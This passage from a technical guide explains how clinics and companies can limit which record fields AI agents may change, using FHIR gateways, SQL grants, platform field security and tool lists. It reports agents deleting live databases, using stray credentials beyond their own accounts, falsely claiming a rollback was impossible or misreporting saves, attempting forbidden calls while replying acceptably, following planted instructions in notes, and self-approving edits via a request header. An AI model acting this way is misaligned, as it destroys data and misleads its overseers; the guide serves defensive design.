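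Clinician approval is a weaker check than it may seem. A suggestion to update a record must include the complete new version and a short description. Suppose the description is "Update mobile number", but the model has also changed the birth date. If the screen shows only the description, a clinician who accepts the suggestion will approve both changes. A suggestion can also contain several actions, and accepting it accepts them all. The checker should therefore examine the new version before the clinician sees the suggestion, and give the record system a list of the changes to display.

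A service can also return system actions, which the record system may apply without anyone's approval. These move the agent from A2 to A3. A clinic that relies on human approval should turn off system actions for the agent's service.

CDS Hooks has an optional feedback feature that reports whether users accepted or overrode each card, and why. A clinic could use it to look for careless approval. If clerks accept nearly every suggestion within a second or two, they probably aren't reading them.

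### A gateway between the agent and the server

A gateway can apply the same list in front of any FHIR server, whatever format the server's own policies use. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* describes an open-source example, HealthClaw Guardrails. The agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data. An edit goes through four stages:

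1. The agent proposes the edit, and the gateway validates it and returns a preview without saving anything.
2. The agent asks the gateway to save the edit. The gateway refuses unless the request includes a short-lived token specifically for writing.
3. The gateway holds the edit until a person confirms it.
4. The gateway sends the edit to the FHIR server and records who proposed and approved it.

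Health Samurai acknowledges a weakness in the third stage. For clinical edits, the calling program itself indicates human approval by setting a line in the request, `X-Human-Confirmed`, so an agent that can set this line can approve its own edits. For actions such as phone calls and text messages, the project replaced the line with a single-use credential from a separate approval process. A clinic should require such a credential for record edits too, so that approval comes from the clerk's own session.

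HealthClaw's self-test covers seven properties, including audit logs and human approval, but none concerns which fields an edit changes. The clinic would have to add its checker after an edit is proposed and before it is saved.

The gateway also hides personal details from the model, which creates a new version of the filtered-read problem. In Health Samurai's example, the gateway shortens the name Maria Alvarez to "M. A." and her birth date to 1974. If an agent sent this version back as a full replacement, it could overwrite her name with initials and her birth date with a year. FHIR accepts a year as a date, so a type check wouldn't catch the error, but the checker's comparison with the stored record would.

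A gateway protects the record only if the agent has no other route to the server. HealthClaw keeps the server's address out of its replies, which makes the agent less likely to bypass the gateway. Giving credentials for the server only to the gateway protects the record better, because the server then rejects the agent's direct requests even if the agent finds the address.

In one version of HealthClaw, a bug made the gateway report success even when a failure to write the audit record had canceled the edit. A front-desk agent would then have told the patient that the clinic had the new number, unless its program had reread the record after saving.

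### The agent's identity and the user's

When an agent works for a signed-in user, the simplest method is to send the user's own access token to the server. *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, a guide from Fire Arrow, another FHIR server vendor, calls this the most secure approach. The agent can see only what the user can see, even if someone plants malicious instructions in a note. This is a strong argument for read access, which is all that Fire Arrow's design allows.

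An agent that edits records needs more than the user's token because, as Fire Arrow notes, the server can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own. If a clinic allows a clerk, but not its agent, to correct birth dates, the server would still accept a correction the agent made with the clerk's token. The log would also list the clerk as the author of the agent's edit.

Alternatively, the agent can use its own service account. The server can then apply rules set for the agent and name it in the log. But an account that serves every patient needs access to all their records. Fire Arrow warns that such accounts cross the boundaries between users, and recommends a dedicated role with minimal permissions.

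The best arrangement identifies both the agent and the user, and the server or gateway permits an edit only if the agent's list and the user's rights both allow it. CDS Hooks already requires tokens that are specific to the service and the current user. SMART can do something similar, because a program signs in under its own identifier on behalf of a user. If patients have no right to edit records directly, the agent needs its own permission to edit them, and the gateway must limit each session to the signed-in patient's records.

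FHIR has two resource types for recording who did what. A Provenance record describes how a particular version of a record came about. After the agent changes Chalmers's phone number, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "Patient/patient-12/_history/24" }],
  "recorded": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
  "agent": [{
    "who": { "reference": "Device/front-desk-agent" },
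    "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Patient/patient-12" }
  }]
}
```

The "agent" field in a FHIR Provenance record can hold any person, organization or device that took part in the change. Here it lists the AI agent as the author of version 24 and Chalmers as the person it acted for. If a clerk approved the edit, the clerk would get a second entry. The gateway should fill in these names from the sign-in system, because a model that writes its own Provenance record can name the wrong author.

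An AuditEvent is an entry in a security log. It can cover reads and refused edits, which have no Provenance because they produce no new version. The clinic needs both AuditEvent and Provenance records to trace a wrong phone number to its author and to find out what else the agent tried to change. HealthClaw keeps patient details out of its audit entries so that staff can safely show the entries to a reviewer. The reviewer has to look at the record's version history to see the old and new values.

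### What record vendors let outside agents change

By late 2026, the large vendors had announced more ways for outside agents to read records than to change them. An Epic executive said in November that the company would build incoming MCP connections in 2027, on the same timetable as outgoing ones, but didn't specify which functions outside agents would be able to use (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Epic's Connectors, launched in October, work in the opposite direction, letting Epic's own agents perform tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

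Two other announcements from the autumn concern access to information. In September, OpenAI introduced a connection that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). In November, athenahealth let patients connect their official records to Anthropic's Claude (Pennic, *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Zocdoc, which is a booking service rather than a record vendor, went further by inviting outside agents to book appointments for patients, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" (Hughes, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, 2026).

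An agent can change a record through the same interfaces as any other program. Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health argued that "MCP is just an API" and has the same limits as the functions behind it. A clinic can look up those functions in its FHIR server's capability statement, which lists the supported operations for each resource type.

Keeler also pointed out that software operating the screens as a person would can sometimes do more than software using the official interfaces. This leaves a serious gap in an allowlist, because an agent that clicks through a clerk's screens doesn't send a patch, so the gateway has nothing to check and SMART scopes don't apply. The agent can change whatever the clerk's account can change. A clinic that needs this method should give the agent a separate account with very few editing rights. Epic's Seth Howard said at the same session that direct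 connections are generally preferable where they exist, because they are faster and cheaper to run.

Howard also said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect. A clinic therefore can't assume that the vendor has reviewed what an outside agent may change.

### What US rules require

The federal certification criterion for standardized interfaces in health record software, 45 CFR 170.315(g)(10), covers reading data about one patient or many. A January 2024 rule requires SMART version 2 from 2026. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, requires servers to support scopes that cover whole resource types and scopes narrowed by search filters. These requirements don't oblige vendors to accept edits from outside programs or to limit edits by field, so a certified system may have no way to restrict an agent to phone numbers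 and addresses.

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to health care organizations and the companies that handle records for them. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version in January 2025, and proposed removing many certification criteria that December, so compliance staff should check the current text of both sets of rules. The technical safeguards in 45 CFR 164.312 require an organization to:

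- give access only to people and software programs that have access rights
- assign each user a unique identifier
- record and examine activity in systems that hold health information
- protect that information "from improper alteration or destruction"

The first requirement covers an AI agent because it mentions software programs. The second and third are hard to meet if the agent works through a nurse's login. The fourth is the closest federal rule to an allowlist, but it lets the organization choose the method. HIPAA's better-known "minimum necessary" standard limits how much information an organization uses, discloses or requests, so it is a better guide to what the agent should read than to which fields it may change.

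## Enforcing the list in business systems and databases

Business databases and sales platforms already have settings that limit edits field by field, so a company can enforce much of its sales agent's allowlist without a gateway. The settings apply to accounts, so the agent needs its own account.

### The sales agent's list as SQL grants

Many companies keep customer records in a relational database, which stores each record as a row in a table, with one column per field. Programs read and change the rows in a language called SQL. An administrator controls access with grants, and a grant can name individual columns. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the sales agent's list might look like this:

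```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_agent;

GRANT SELECT (id, last_name, phone, mobile_phone), UPDATE (phone)
  ON contact TO sales_agent;

GRANT SELECT (id, name, next_step), UPDATE (next_step)
  ON opportunity TO sales_agent;
```

SELECT is permission to read a column, and UPDATE is permission to change it. The agent needs both, because an edit to one contact has to find that contact by its identifier. These grants lead to the following results:

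| Statement from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| `UPDATE contact SET phone = '555 0199' WHERE id = 27` | Saved |
| `UPDATE contact SET mobile_phone = '555 0199' WHERE id = 27` | Refused |
| `UPDATE opportunity SET next_step = 'Send contract', amount = 0 WHERE id = 9` | Refused, including the next step |
| `DELETE FROM contact WHERE id = 27` | Refused |
| `UPDATE contact SET phone = mobile_phone WHERE id = 27` | Saved |
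| `UPDATE contact SET phone = NULL` | Saved, and erases every contact's business number |

The third statement is a mixed edit, and PostgreSQL rejects all of it. The fifth is a copy, which PostgreSQL allows because the agent may read the source column. The SELECT grants therefore also determine which stored values the agent can copy into a permitted field.

The last statement is the most dangerous because it has no WHERE clause, so it applies to every row, and a grant can't limit how many rows a statement changes. Requiring the column to have a value would block this version, but the agent could still give every contact the same wrong number. To prevent that, an administrator can revoke the UPDATE grant and let the agent run only a stored function that changes one contact's number at a time.

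Grants also can't check whether a value is true. The column's type can limit next_step to 255 characters, but it can't detect text that promises an unapproved discount.

Column grants follow deny by default, so the agent can't change a new column until somebody grants access. A grant on the whole table covers new columns automatically. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* describes the common mistake of granting UPDATE on a table and then revoking it for one column. The table grant stays in force, so the agent can still change that column.

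An account has the combined permissions of all the roles it belongs to, plus anything granted to PUBLIC, which covers every role. Superusers bypass grants altogether, and a table's owner has all privileges on it by default. An agent that uses the same login as the company's main application is often connected as a superuser or the tables' owner, in which case the grants above do not restrict it.

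If the agent also needs to create contacts, the administrator can grant INSERT on specific columns. The other columns then take their default values, according to Postgres Pro's *Privileges*.

### Limiting whose records the agent may change

Column grants apply to every row in the table. Row security adds the limit on whose records the agent may change. Suppose each salesperson's agent has its own login, which belongs to the sales_agent role, and each contact has a readable column, agent_login, that holds the login responsible for it:

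```sql
ALTER TABLE contact ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_contacts ON contact TO sales_agent
  USING (agent_login = current_user);
```

The agent can now see and change only its own salesperson's contacts. The condition must hold for a row both before and after an edit. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* shows this in a similar example about account managers. An edit must satisfy both the column grants and the row policy.

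Once row security is on, an account with no applicable policy can't see or update any rows, according to the copy of the PostgreSQL manual at begriffs open source. This default is safe for agents but can lock out staff, so the administrator should write the staff policies first. Adding a second policy for the agent usually widens its access, because PostgreSQL by default allows access to a row if any policy permits it.

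If the agent tries to update a contact that a row security policy hides from it, PostgreSQL changes zero rows and reports no error. The agent's program should therefore check the row count before it treats the edit as saved.

Some databases can limit both columns and rows in one grant. Sybase's *Granting access to update data* gives a medical example in which all staff can update a patient's address and phone number, but only the patient's primary physician can change the medical status. The grant itself includes the physician condition, so the administrator doesn't need a separate row policy.

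### Field security in Salesforce, Dataverse and ServiceNow

Sales platforms put their own permission system in front of the database. The main difference between them is how they treat a field that no rule mentions:

| System | A field that no rule mentions | Who or what can bypass the field limits |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL column grants | The agent can't change it | Superusers and table owners |
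| Salesforce field-level security | The agent can't change it, except for some required fields | Custom code that runs with system permissions |
| Microsoft Dataverse column security | The agent can change it if it can edit the table | System administrators |
| ServiceNow access rules | Depends on the wildcard rules | Administrators and some server scripts |

In Salesforce, an administrator would give the agent its own user and a permission set that makes only Contact.Phone and Opportunity.NextStep editable. Permission sets only add access, so the user's profile has to be narrow too. Some required fields, such as an opportunity's stage and close date, stay editable for anyone who can edit opportunities. The company can block those edits with a validation rule that rejects a save when, for example, the agent's user changes the stage.

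Dataverse, the data store behind Dynamics 365, leaves columns unsecured until an administrator turns on column security for each one. After that, only administrators and users with a suitable security profile can change the column. This makes column security a denylist, so the agent can change any column added later until an administrator secures it. Staff also need a suitable profile to keep editing a secured column.

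ServiceNow, a platform for IT support and other internal requests, has access rules for tables and for fields, and a user must pass both to change a field. A rule can require a role, a condition on the record or a certain result from a script. A wildcard rule covers every field that has no rule of its own. To build an allowlist, the administrator would write a wildcard rule that the agent's role fails, and rules that the role passes for the few fields the agent may change.

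### Permitting or refusing whole tools

Other controls work on tools instead of fields. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows a policy that blocks every tool call unless the tool carries a label saying that it only reads data. The condition is one line:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The `false` inside the brackets is the value Google Cloud assumes when a tool has no label, so the policy treats an unlabeled tool as one that writes and blocks it. Google Cloud calls this a deny policy, but it works as an allowlist of read-only tools. It applies to everyone who uses the project but doesn't cover tools from other companies' servers.

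This suits agents that should only look things up. The sales agent has to write, so its administrator needs a way to turn on selected tools. Zscaler's *Write Operations* documents one, in a server that lets agents manage the company's network security products. All write tools are off at first. An operator has to turn writing on and also list the permitted tools by name or pattern:

```
zscaler-mcp --enable-write-tools --write-tools "zpa_create_*,zia_update_*"
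```

No setting enables all write tools at once, but a broad pattern such as `zpa_*` permits every write tool for one product, including any that a later version adds under the same prefix. Listing tools by their full names permits only the tools listed.

Zscaler also requires confirmation for every deletion. If the agent's software can display a prompt, a person chooses "delete" or "cancel" without the model's involvement. Otherwise, the server sends the agent a single-use token, which the agent should return only after a person approves. The token is valid only for the exact deletion it describes and expires after five minutes by default. However, Zscaler warns that a hijacked agent can return the token without asking anyone. An approval line that the calling program fills in itself has the same weakness.

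A tool list permits every edit that the listed tools can make. If it includes a general update_contact tool, the sales agent can change any field that the account can change. Listing a change_business_phone tool instead has nearly the same effect as permitting one field. Tool lists are therefore most useful with narrow tools, and column grants are a good second layer in case a tool's code has a mistake.

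### Three incidents and a study of database mistakes

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three cases in which coding agents deleted a company's live data:

- In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr reported that an agent from Replit had deleted an application's database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked.
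- In February 2026, an agent at DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated description of what was there. It deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS used an overly powerful access token from an unrelated file to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and now delays deletions.

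Column grants wouldn't have prevented the second or third deletion, because those agents acted on the infrastructure that the database runs on. In all three cases, the data survived because somebody kept a copy, or a way to undo the deletion, that the agent couldn't reach.

Kaya and colleagues then studied mistakes inside the database, registering their hypotheses in October 2026 before collecting data. In the first part, scripts made 22 typical mistakes on four SQL databases. In the second, six small open-weight models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The setting was an invented online shop with live data and a separate area for testing. The tasks included freeing disk space, clearing test data and summarizing support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete orders.

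One record in fifty carried a legal-hold mark. The main outcome was permanent loss, meaning the agent destroyed or altered marked records when the task didn't call for it, and the database's own undo couldn't restore them. Agents had either the account from the vendor's quick-start guide, which usually has full access, or a least-privilege account, which on most systems couldn't drop or empty a whole table but could still change and delete rows.

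The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models. "Any record" includes a backup copy of the orders stored beside the live data, and "original records" excludes it. SQLite is not included because it has no user accounts.

| System | Any record, full access | Any record, least privilege | Original records, full access | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
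| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

Withholding destructive commands helped where those commands had caused the losses. On Valkey, commands that empty an entire database caused nearly all the losses of original data, and agents using the least-privilege account couldn't run them. On MySQL, PostgreSQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the restriction mainly protected the backup copy or made little difference, because most losses of original data came from ordinary deletions and updates that the account still allowed. In the disk-space task, agents that couldn't empty or drop a table sometimes deleted rows from it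 instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Many other losses came from an instruction planted in a note. On the four SQL systems in this part, agents that read the note followed it 35% to 48% of the time.

The sales agent's grants are stricter than the study's least-privilege accounts because they don't include DELETE at all. The grants would have blocked the SQL deletions, but not an update that blanks every phone number. In the scripted part of the study, least privilege stopped none of the six mass-update cases.

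Kaya and colleagues also tested a denylist, a filter that blocks statements matching destructive patterns before they reach the database. In the scripted tests it did as well as least privilege in five of nine classes of mistake, better in three and worse in one. It blocked all six mass updates and half of the mass deletions, while least privilege blocked none of the updates and a quarter of the deletions. But the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week, so the filter was unusually likely to recognize them. It also failed where it had known gaps. A company can reasonably use such a filter in addition to grants, for instance to refuse any update without a WHERE clause.

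Neither control stopped a cleanup meant for test data from running on live data, because that type of statement was allowed and only its target was wrong. A sales agent that changes the right field on the wrong contact makes the same kind of mistake, which only row-level security or a check of the record's identity could catch.

Backups were more effective than either control at limiting permanent loss. In the scripted part, the vendors' minimum backup setups undid every loss of marked records. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Agents using Cassandra destroyed marked records in 62 of 432 full-access trials, and the snapshots restored them all. But in 215 of the 392 full-access trials with permanent loss, the only thing lost was the backup copy beside the live data. Staff should therefore keep backups where the agent's account can't reach them, and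 should compare the data itself after an incident, since agents sometimes misreport what they saved.

Agents sometimes used credentials within their reach that gave more access than their own accounts. Operators should keep passwords and tokens out of every table, file and note the agent can read, and disable default administrator logins. Otherwise the agent may be able to bypass the limits on its own account.

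The study is better evidence about database settings than about how often today's agents cause damage. The models were small enough to run on one laptop, although the largest lost data about as often as the smaller ones. Even with full access, the models finished just 8% to 26% of their ordinary tasks on Valkey, Kafka and MongoDB. Valkey's loss figure is high partly because the test setup put the live data in the database where every connection starts, which accounts for 23 of its 57 losses.

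Each percentage comes from 432 trials, but these repeat only 12 basic tasks. When the analysis allows for this, the differences in original records aren't statistically significant for any single system. Kaya and colleagues added the count of original records after seeing the first results, and no person independently validated the automatic scoring. They also disclose that they develop a database tool. The explanation for the pattern is still convincing, because it follows from which commands each account could run.

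### CRM-Agent-Bench

The database study used an artificial setting in which agents wrote raw commands. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) instead tests agents that use business tools and talk to a simulated customer. The Salesforce benchmark has 555 tasks in nine areas, including sales, payments and customer support. Each task starts with fresh synthetic records and has its own list of checks, which can cover the tools the agent must call, the arguments, the order of calls, the reply to the customer and the final state of the records. An agent passes a task only if every check succeeds. The 16 systems tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks.

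In 165 tasks, the checks include at least one prohibition. A prohibition can cover a tool the agent must not call, an argument it must not use (such as another customer's identifier), or a record that must stay the same. Across all 16 systems, agents violated at least one prohibition in 232 of 2,640 runs, or 8.8%, with rates for individual systems ranging from 4.8% to 15.2%. In another 644 runs, agents respected every prohibition but failed the task for other reasons, such as skipping a required step.

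The 8.8% includes attempts that the business software blocked, so it overstates how often agents did damage. Changes to protected records seem to have been rarer. Banerjee and colleagues examined 650 runs in which the agent's replies were acceptable but the run failed. In 95 of them the agent made a forbidden call or used a forbidden argument, and in 3 it changed a protected record. However, the checks cover only the records and fields that each task names. When the researchers added an unauthorized $1 transfer between two accounts, the checks for that task didn't detect it. Comparing the complete records before and after would have revealed the transfer.

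The benchmark's standard setup also keeps many forbidden tools away from the agent. At the start of each turn, a routing step picks the one group of tools the agent can use. A separate count covered 2,176 runs with restricted tools or arguments, and in 42.6% of them no restricted tool was ever available. An agent that avoided a forbidden call in such a run may have had no way to make it. This supports limiting tools, but it also means the compliance rates don't measure how well the models would behave with every tool available.

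Some failures involve only permitted actions. In one run, an agent handled a $15.50 purchase correctly, then repeated the whole checkout when the customer asked for more details. The customer received 310 loyalty points instead of 155. An allowlist of tools or fields would have permitted both checkouts. Stopping the second would require a rule in the payment system against repeating the same order.

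In one task, the agent has access to a forbidden tool, but the business software enforces its own rule. A customer asks the agent to reschedule someone else's appointment and claims to have permission. All 16 agents had the tool for taking an appointment off the schedule, and 13 tried to use it on that appointment. They made 19 calls, and the software rejected every one because the customer didn't own the appointment. Twelve of those 13 agents still gave the customer an acceptable reply, so a manager reading only the conversations would probably have missed the attempts. The company would need to log rejected calls to find them.

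## Fields the designers did not anticipate

An allowlist's designers can only consider the fields they know about. A record may have others they overlooked, administrators may add more later, and other software may use a familiar field in a way that nobody mentioned. Web developers ran into hidden fields years before AI agents existed, and they call the problem mass assignment.

### Mass assignment

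Web frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build websites, can copy every field of a submitted form into a database record with one command. If a visitor guesses the name of a field that the form didn't display and adds it to the request, the command saves that field too.

On March 4, 2012, a user exploited an unprotected form field on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. The form let users update the public keys that identify their computers. According to Exploit Intel's vulnerability record *CVE-2012-2055*, the unprotected field was user_id, which sets whose key it is. The user assigned a key to the account of Rails, the web framework that GitHub's own site used, then added a file to the Rails project as a demonstration. According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), the attack began at 8:49 a.m. and compromised three accounts, and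 GitHub had a fix in place by 9:53 a.m. GitHub attributed the vulnerability to a failure to check incoming form parameters.

The user had raised the problem with the developers of Rails three days earlier. GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) reports no malicious intent. Rails already had an allowlist setting, but programmers had to turn it on. According to the blogger jtimberman (2012), somebody had asked three months before for new Rails applications to use an allowlist by default. The project closed that request a few days before the incident.

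MITRE's *CWE-915*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, now covers this fault. It applies to any program that accepts several fields for a record without properly controlling which ones the sender may change. Known cases include an online shop where attackers could skip the payment step and a language-model application that let people change a sensitive variable. MITRE recommends allowlists over denylists, although one of its own code examples uses a denylist of three names. That denylist works because the programming language fixes those three names, but a company's administrators can add fields to a record at any time.

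The nonprofit OWASP ranked a broader version of the problem third on its 2023 list of security risks for web interfaces. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks 2023* (2023) explains that the category combines mass assignment with exposing fields the user shouldn't read. *Broken object property level authorization*, which reproduces OWASP's advice, tells developers to allow changes only to fields the client should update.

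An agent's general update tool has the same fault if it saves whatever fields the model supplies. The agent doesn't need to guess the field names, because its lookup tool usually returns the whole record with every field labeled. MITRE also suggests exposing a separate function for each intended field, which is the same idea as a narrow tool.

### How an upgrade affects three kinds of list

Suppose a company's sales contacts have these fields, and the sales agent may change everything except the customer account:

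```json
{
  "Phone": "555 0142",
  "AccountId": "account-9",
  "MailingAddress": { "street": "12 Hill Road", "city": "Leeds" }
}
```

The company could write this rule as a denylist containing only /AccountId. It could also write an allowlist of exact fields (/Phone, /MailingAddress/street and /MailingAddress/city) or a shorter allowlist with the prefix /MailingAddress. At this point all three lists permit the same edits. An upgrade then adds CreditHold, which stops new orders, and taxRegion, which is part of the address:

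```json
{
  "Phone": "555 0142",
  "AccountId": "account-9",
  "CreditHold": false,
  "MailingAddress": { "street": "12 Hill Road", "city": "Leeds", "taxRegion": "UK" }
}
```

| Field | Denylist | Exact fields | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| /Phone | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| /AccountId | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| /MailingAddress/street | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| /MailingAddress/city | Permits | Permits | Permits |
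| /CreditHold (new) | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| /MailingAddress/taxRegion (new) | Permits | Refuses | Permits |

Nobody edited the lists, but the agent can now change two new fields under the denylist, one under the prefix list and none under the exact list. However, the exact list can leave a record inconsistent. If a customer moves abroad, the agent can update the street and city but not the tax region. The checker could send address changes to staff until somebody has reviewed the new field.

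The clinic's entries for `Patient.telecom` and `Patient.address` also work as prefixes. The clinic should replace them with exact paths such as `/telecom/*/value` and `/address/*/city`. When the agent adds a phone number, it also needs to set the number's type and use, so the allowlist can permit those two fields in new items only.

FHIR's own rules show what to expect from future versions. Once HL7 has declared part of the standard normative, or stable, it promises not to rename fields or move them. HL7 still permits several kinds of change, and they affect lists differently:

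| Change | Allowlist of exact paths and values | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| A new optional field, anywhere in a record | Refuses the new field | Leaves the new field open |
| A new code for an existing field | Refuses the new code | Permits the new code |
| A field with one value becomes a list | May refuse legitimate edits, because the path changes | May stop protecting the field, for the same reason |

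Health Samurai's *FHIR R6 Release Date & What's New (2026 Update)* describes Release 4 as the default for production use and gives late 2026 as the expected date for the final version of Release 6. A clinic that moves straight from 4 to 6 will have to review the changes from two releases. HL7 generates a list of structural differences that makes this much easier, but the list doesn't yet cover profiles (extra restrictions that a country or project places on a resource type). According to Health Samurai, the resource types that HL7 has moved out of the core standard will follow their own release schedules, so a review tied only to the core releases would miss changes to them.

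A sales system's fields can change without a software release. A small program can compare the current fields with the last reviewed set every night and send any differences to whoever owns the allowlist. The agent can't use a new field until that person has reviewed it, which may take days if the alerts are frequent.

### Extensions

Extensions exist because FHIR's designers left uncommon requirements out of the core standard. According to HL7's *Extensibility*, an extension can contain other extensions. In HL7's example, an extension for a patient's citizenship contains a passport number, which a list of FHIR's standard fields would not include.

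Even a simple value can have extensions. JSON has no room for them inside a date or a piece of text, so FHIR puts them in a second field whose name starts with an underscore. HL7 gives this example:

```json
{
  "birthDate": "1970-03-30",
  "_birthDate": {
    "extension": [{ "url": ".../text", "valueString": "Easter 1970" }]
  }
}
```

A denylist that contains only /birthDate still lets an agent change /\_birthDate, which holds extensions to the date, and a program might display an extension's text instead of the date. An allowlist of exact paths blocks changes to both fields if it includes neither. An allowlist entry for the prefix /telecom permits extensions on every phone number, because their paths begin with /telecom.

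The checker should refuse any edit that adds, changes or removes an extension unless that extension is on the allowlist. The allowlist entry should identify the extension by its URL, which points to a published definition, because the extension's position in the record can change. The checker shouldn't refuse an edit just because the stored record already has extensions. HL7 says applications should not reject records for that reason, and doing so would block edits to a large share of real patients' records.

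This defense conflicts with HL7's other advice that a program changing part of a record should remove any extensions it doesn't understand from that part. The change may have made those extensions false. Suppose the clinic uses an extension to mark a phone number as verified. After the agent replaces the number, the mark is wrong, but the allowlist blocks the agent from removing it. A narrow tool's code could clear the mark if the tool had its own allowlist entry. Until the clinic writes that entry, the checker should pass edits to verified numbers to a clerk, so those edits will take longer.

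### Modifier extensions

A program that doesn't recognize an ordinary extension can usually ignore it when reading a record. It can't safely ignore a modifier extension, which changes the meaning of the data around it. FHIR stores these separately, in a field called modifierExtension. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* includes an example like this one, shortened here:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
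  "modifierExtension": [{ "url": ".../anti-prescription", "valueBoolean": true }],
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Oxycodone 10 MG Oral Tablet" }
}
```

The second line changes this record from an active order for an opioid into an instruction that the patient must not receive the drug. Other HL7 examples turn a diagnosis into a family history of the disease, or mark a next of kin as someone staff must not contact.

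An agent could do harm by adding or removing a modifier, which an allowlist of exact paths prevents. It could also misunderstand a record and make a harmful change that the allowlist permits. For example, a clinic might use a modifier to mark one appointment as the master record for a 12-week course of treatment. If the patient asked to cancel one visit, an agent that ignored the modifier could cancel the whole course. The allowlist would not block this because the patch would contain only the permitted status.

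Under HL7's Release 4, a system must not modify a record or element that contains modifiers it doesn't understand. Read literally, this rule would let an unknown modifier on the next of kin block a change to the patient's own phone number. HL7 later accepted narrower wording in *Be clearer about not updating resources with unknown modifiers*, though the Release 4 page still has the old sentence. Under the narrower rule, an unknown modifier blocks a change only if it is on the whole record, the element being changed or the elements around it.

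The clinic can enforce this with a registry of the modifiers it knows, similar to the one HL7 recommends for copying records into research databases. Before an edit, the checker looks for modifiers in the places that the narrower rule covers. If it finds one that isn't in the registry, it refuses the edit and a person takes over. FHIR doesn't allow modifiers inside phone numbers or addresses, so for the front-desk agent the checker mostly needs to look at the top level of the record. GoFHIR, a validator for FHIR records, also treats the two kinds of extension differently, giving a warning for an unknown ordinary extension and an error for an unknown modifier.

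This rule probably blocks few edits at most clinics, since HL7 had defined only five modifier extensions when it was revising Release 3. But vendors can define their own, and software that turns doctors' notes into records can attach a modifier to every statement like "no evidence of pneumonia". A clinic can count the modifiers in its own records before launch and add the common ones to the registry.

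### Closed schemas

A closed schema rejects any field it doesn't list, while an open schema checks the fields it lists and lets the rest through. Most business interfaces are designed for programs that accept unlisted fields when reading data. Intercom, which sells customer support software, tells developers to make their programs ignore any field they don't recognize, so that it can add fields without breaking those programs. A checker that ignored unrecognized fields in an agent's edits would let through changes to every field its designers did not anticipate.

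The developer of an early FHIR server reports in Health Intersections' *#FHIR and Postels Robustness Principle* (2015) that the server validated everything it received, and that this mainly sent implementers to other servers that accepted their data. Strict validation also fails when a newer system starts sending fields from a later version of the standard.

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by using a closed schema for the agent's input and an open one for the stored record. Old records can then contain anything, while the agent can send only what the tool expects. In JSON Schema, a common format for describing tool arguments, the last line here closes the schema:

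```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "system": { "enum": ["phone", "email"] },
    "use": { "enum": ["home", "work", "mobile"] },
    "value": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["system", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Schemas in this format are open by default, so a developer who forgets that line leaves the schema open. The closed schema above rejects fax numbers and any contact detail with an expiry date, both of which FHIR allows, so staff would have to enter them.

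Some record systems apply similar limits themselves. Oracle's *Patch Operations* lists the exact paths that a program may patch in a patient record. For example, a program that adds an identifier must include its type, system and value, and must not include the "assigner" or "use" fields. A clinic would still need to test whether the server accepts an extension in the identifier.

Testing matters because servers may ignore unknown fields without reporting it. In FHIR Chat's *Invalid values in json ignored quietly* (2017), a developer sent a server a record with an invented field and received no error, but the field was missing from the record afterwards. HL7 once gave servers a standard way to declare whether they accepted unknown content. HL7's *FHIR-27932* notes that Release 4 removed it and requests a replacement that covers unknown extensions.

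### Contained records and Bundles

A FHIR record can hold another complete record inside it. HL7 intends this for cases where the inner record can't exist independently, such as a surgeon about whom the sender knows only a name. The outer record might be a diagnosis and the inner one a practitioner:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "code": { "text": "Appendicitis" },
  "asserter": { "reference": "#surgeon" },
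  "contained": [{
    "resourceType": "Practitioner",
    "id": "surgeon",
    "name": [{ "text": "Dr. Lee" }]
  }]
}
```

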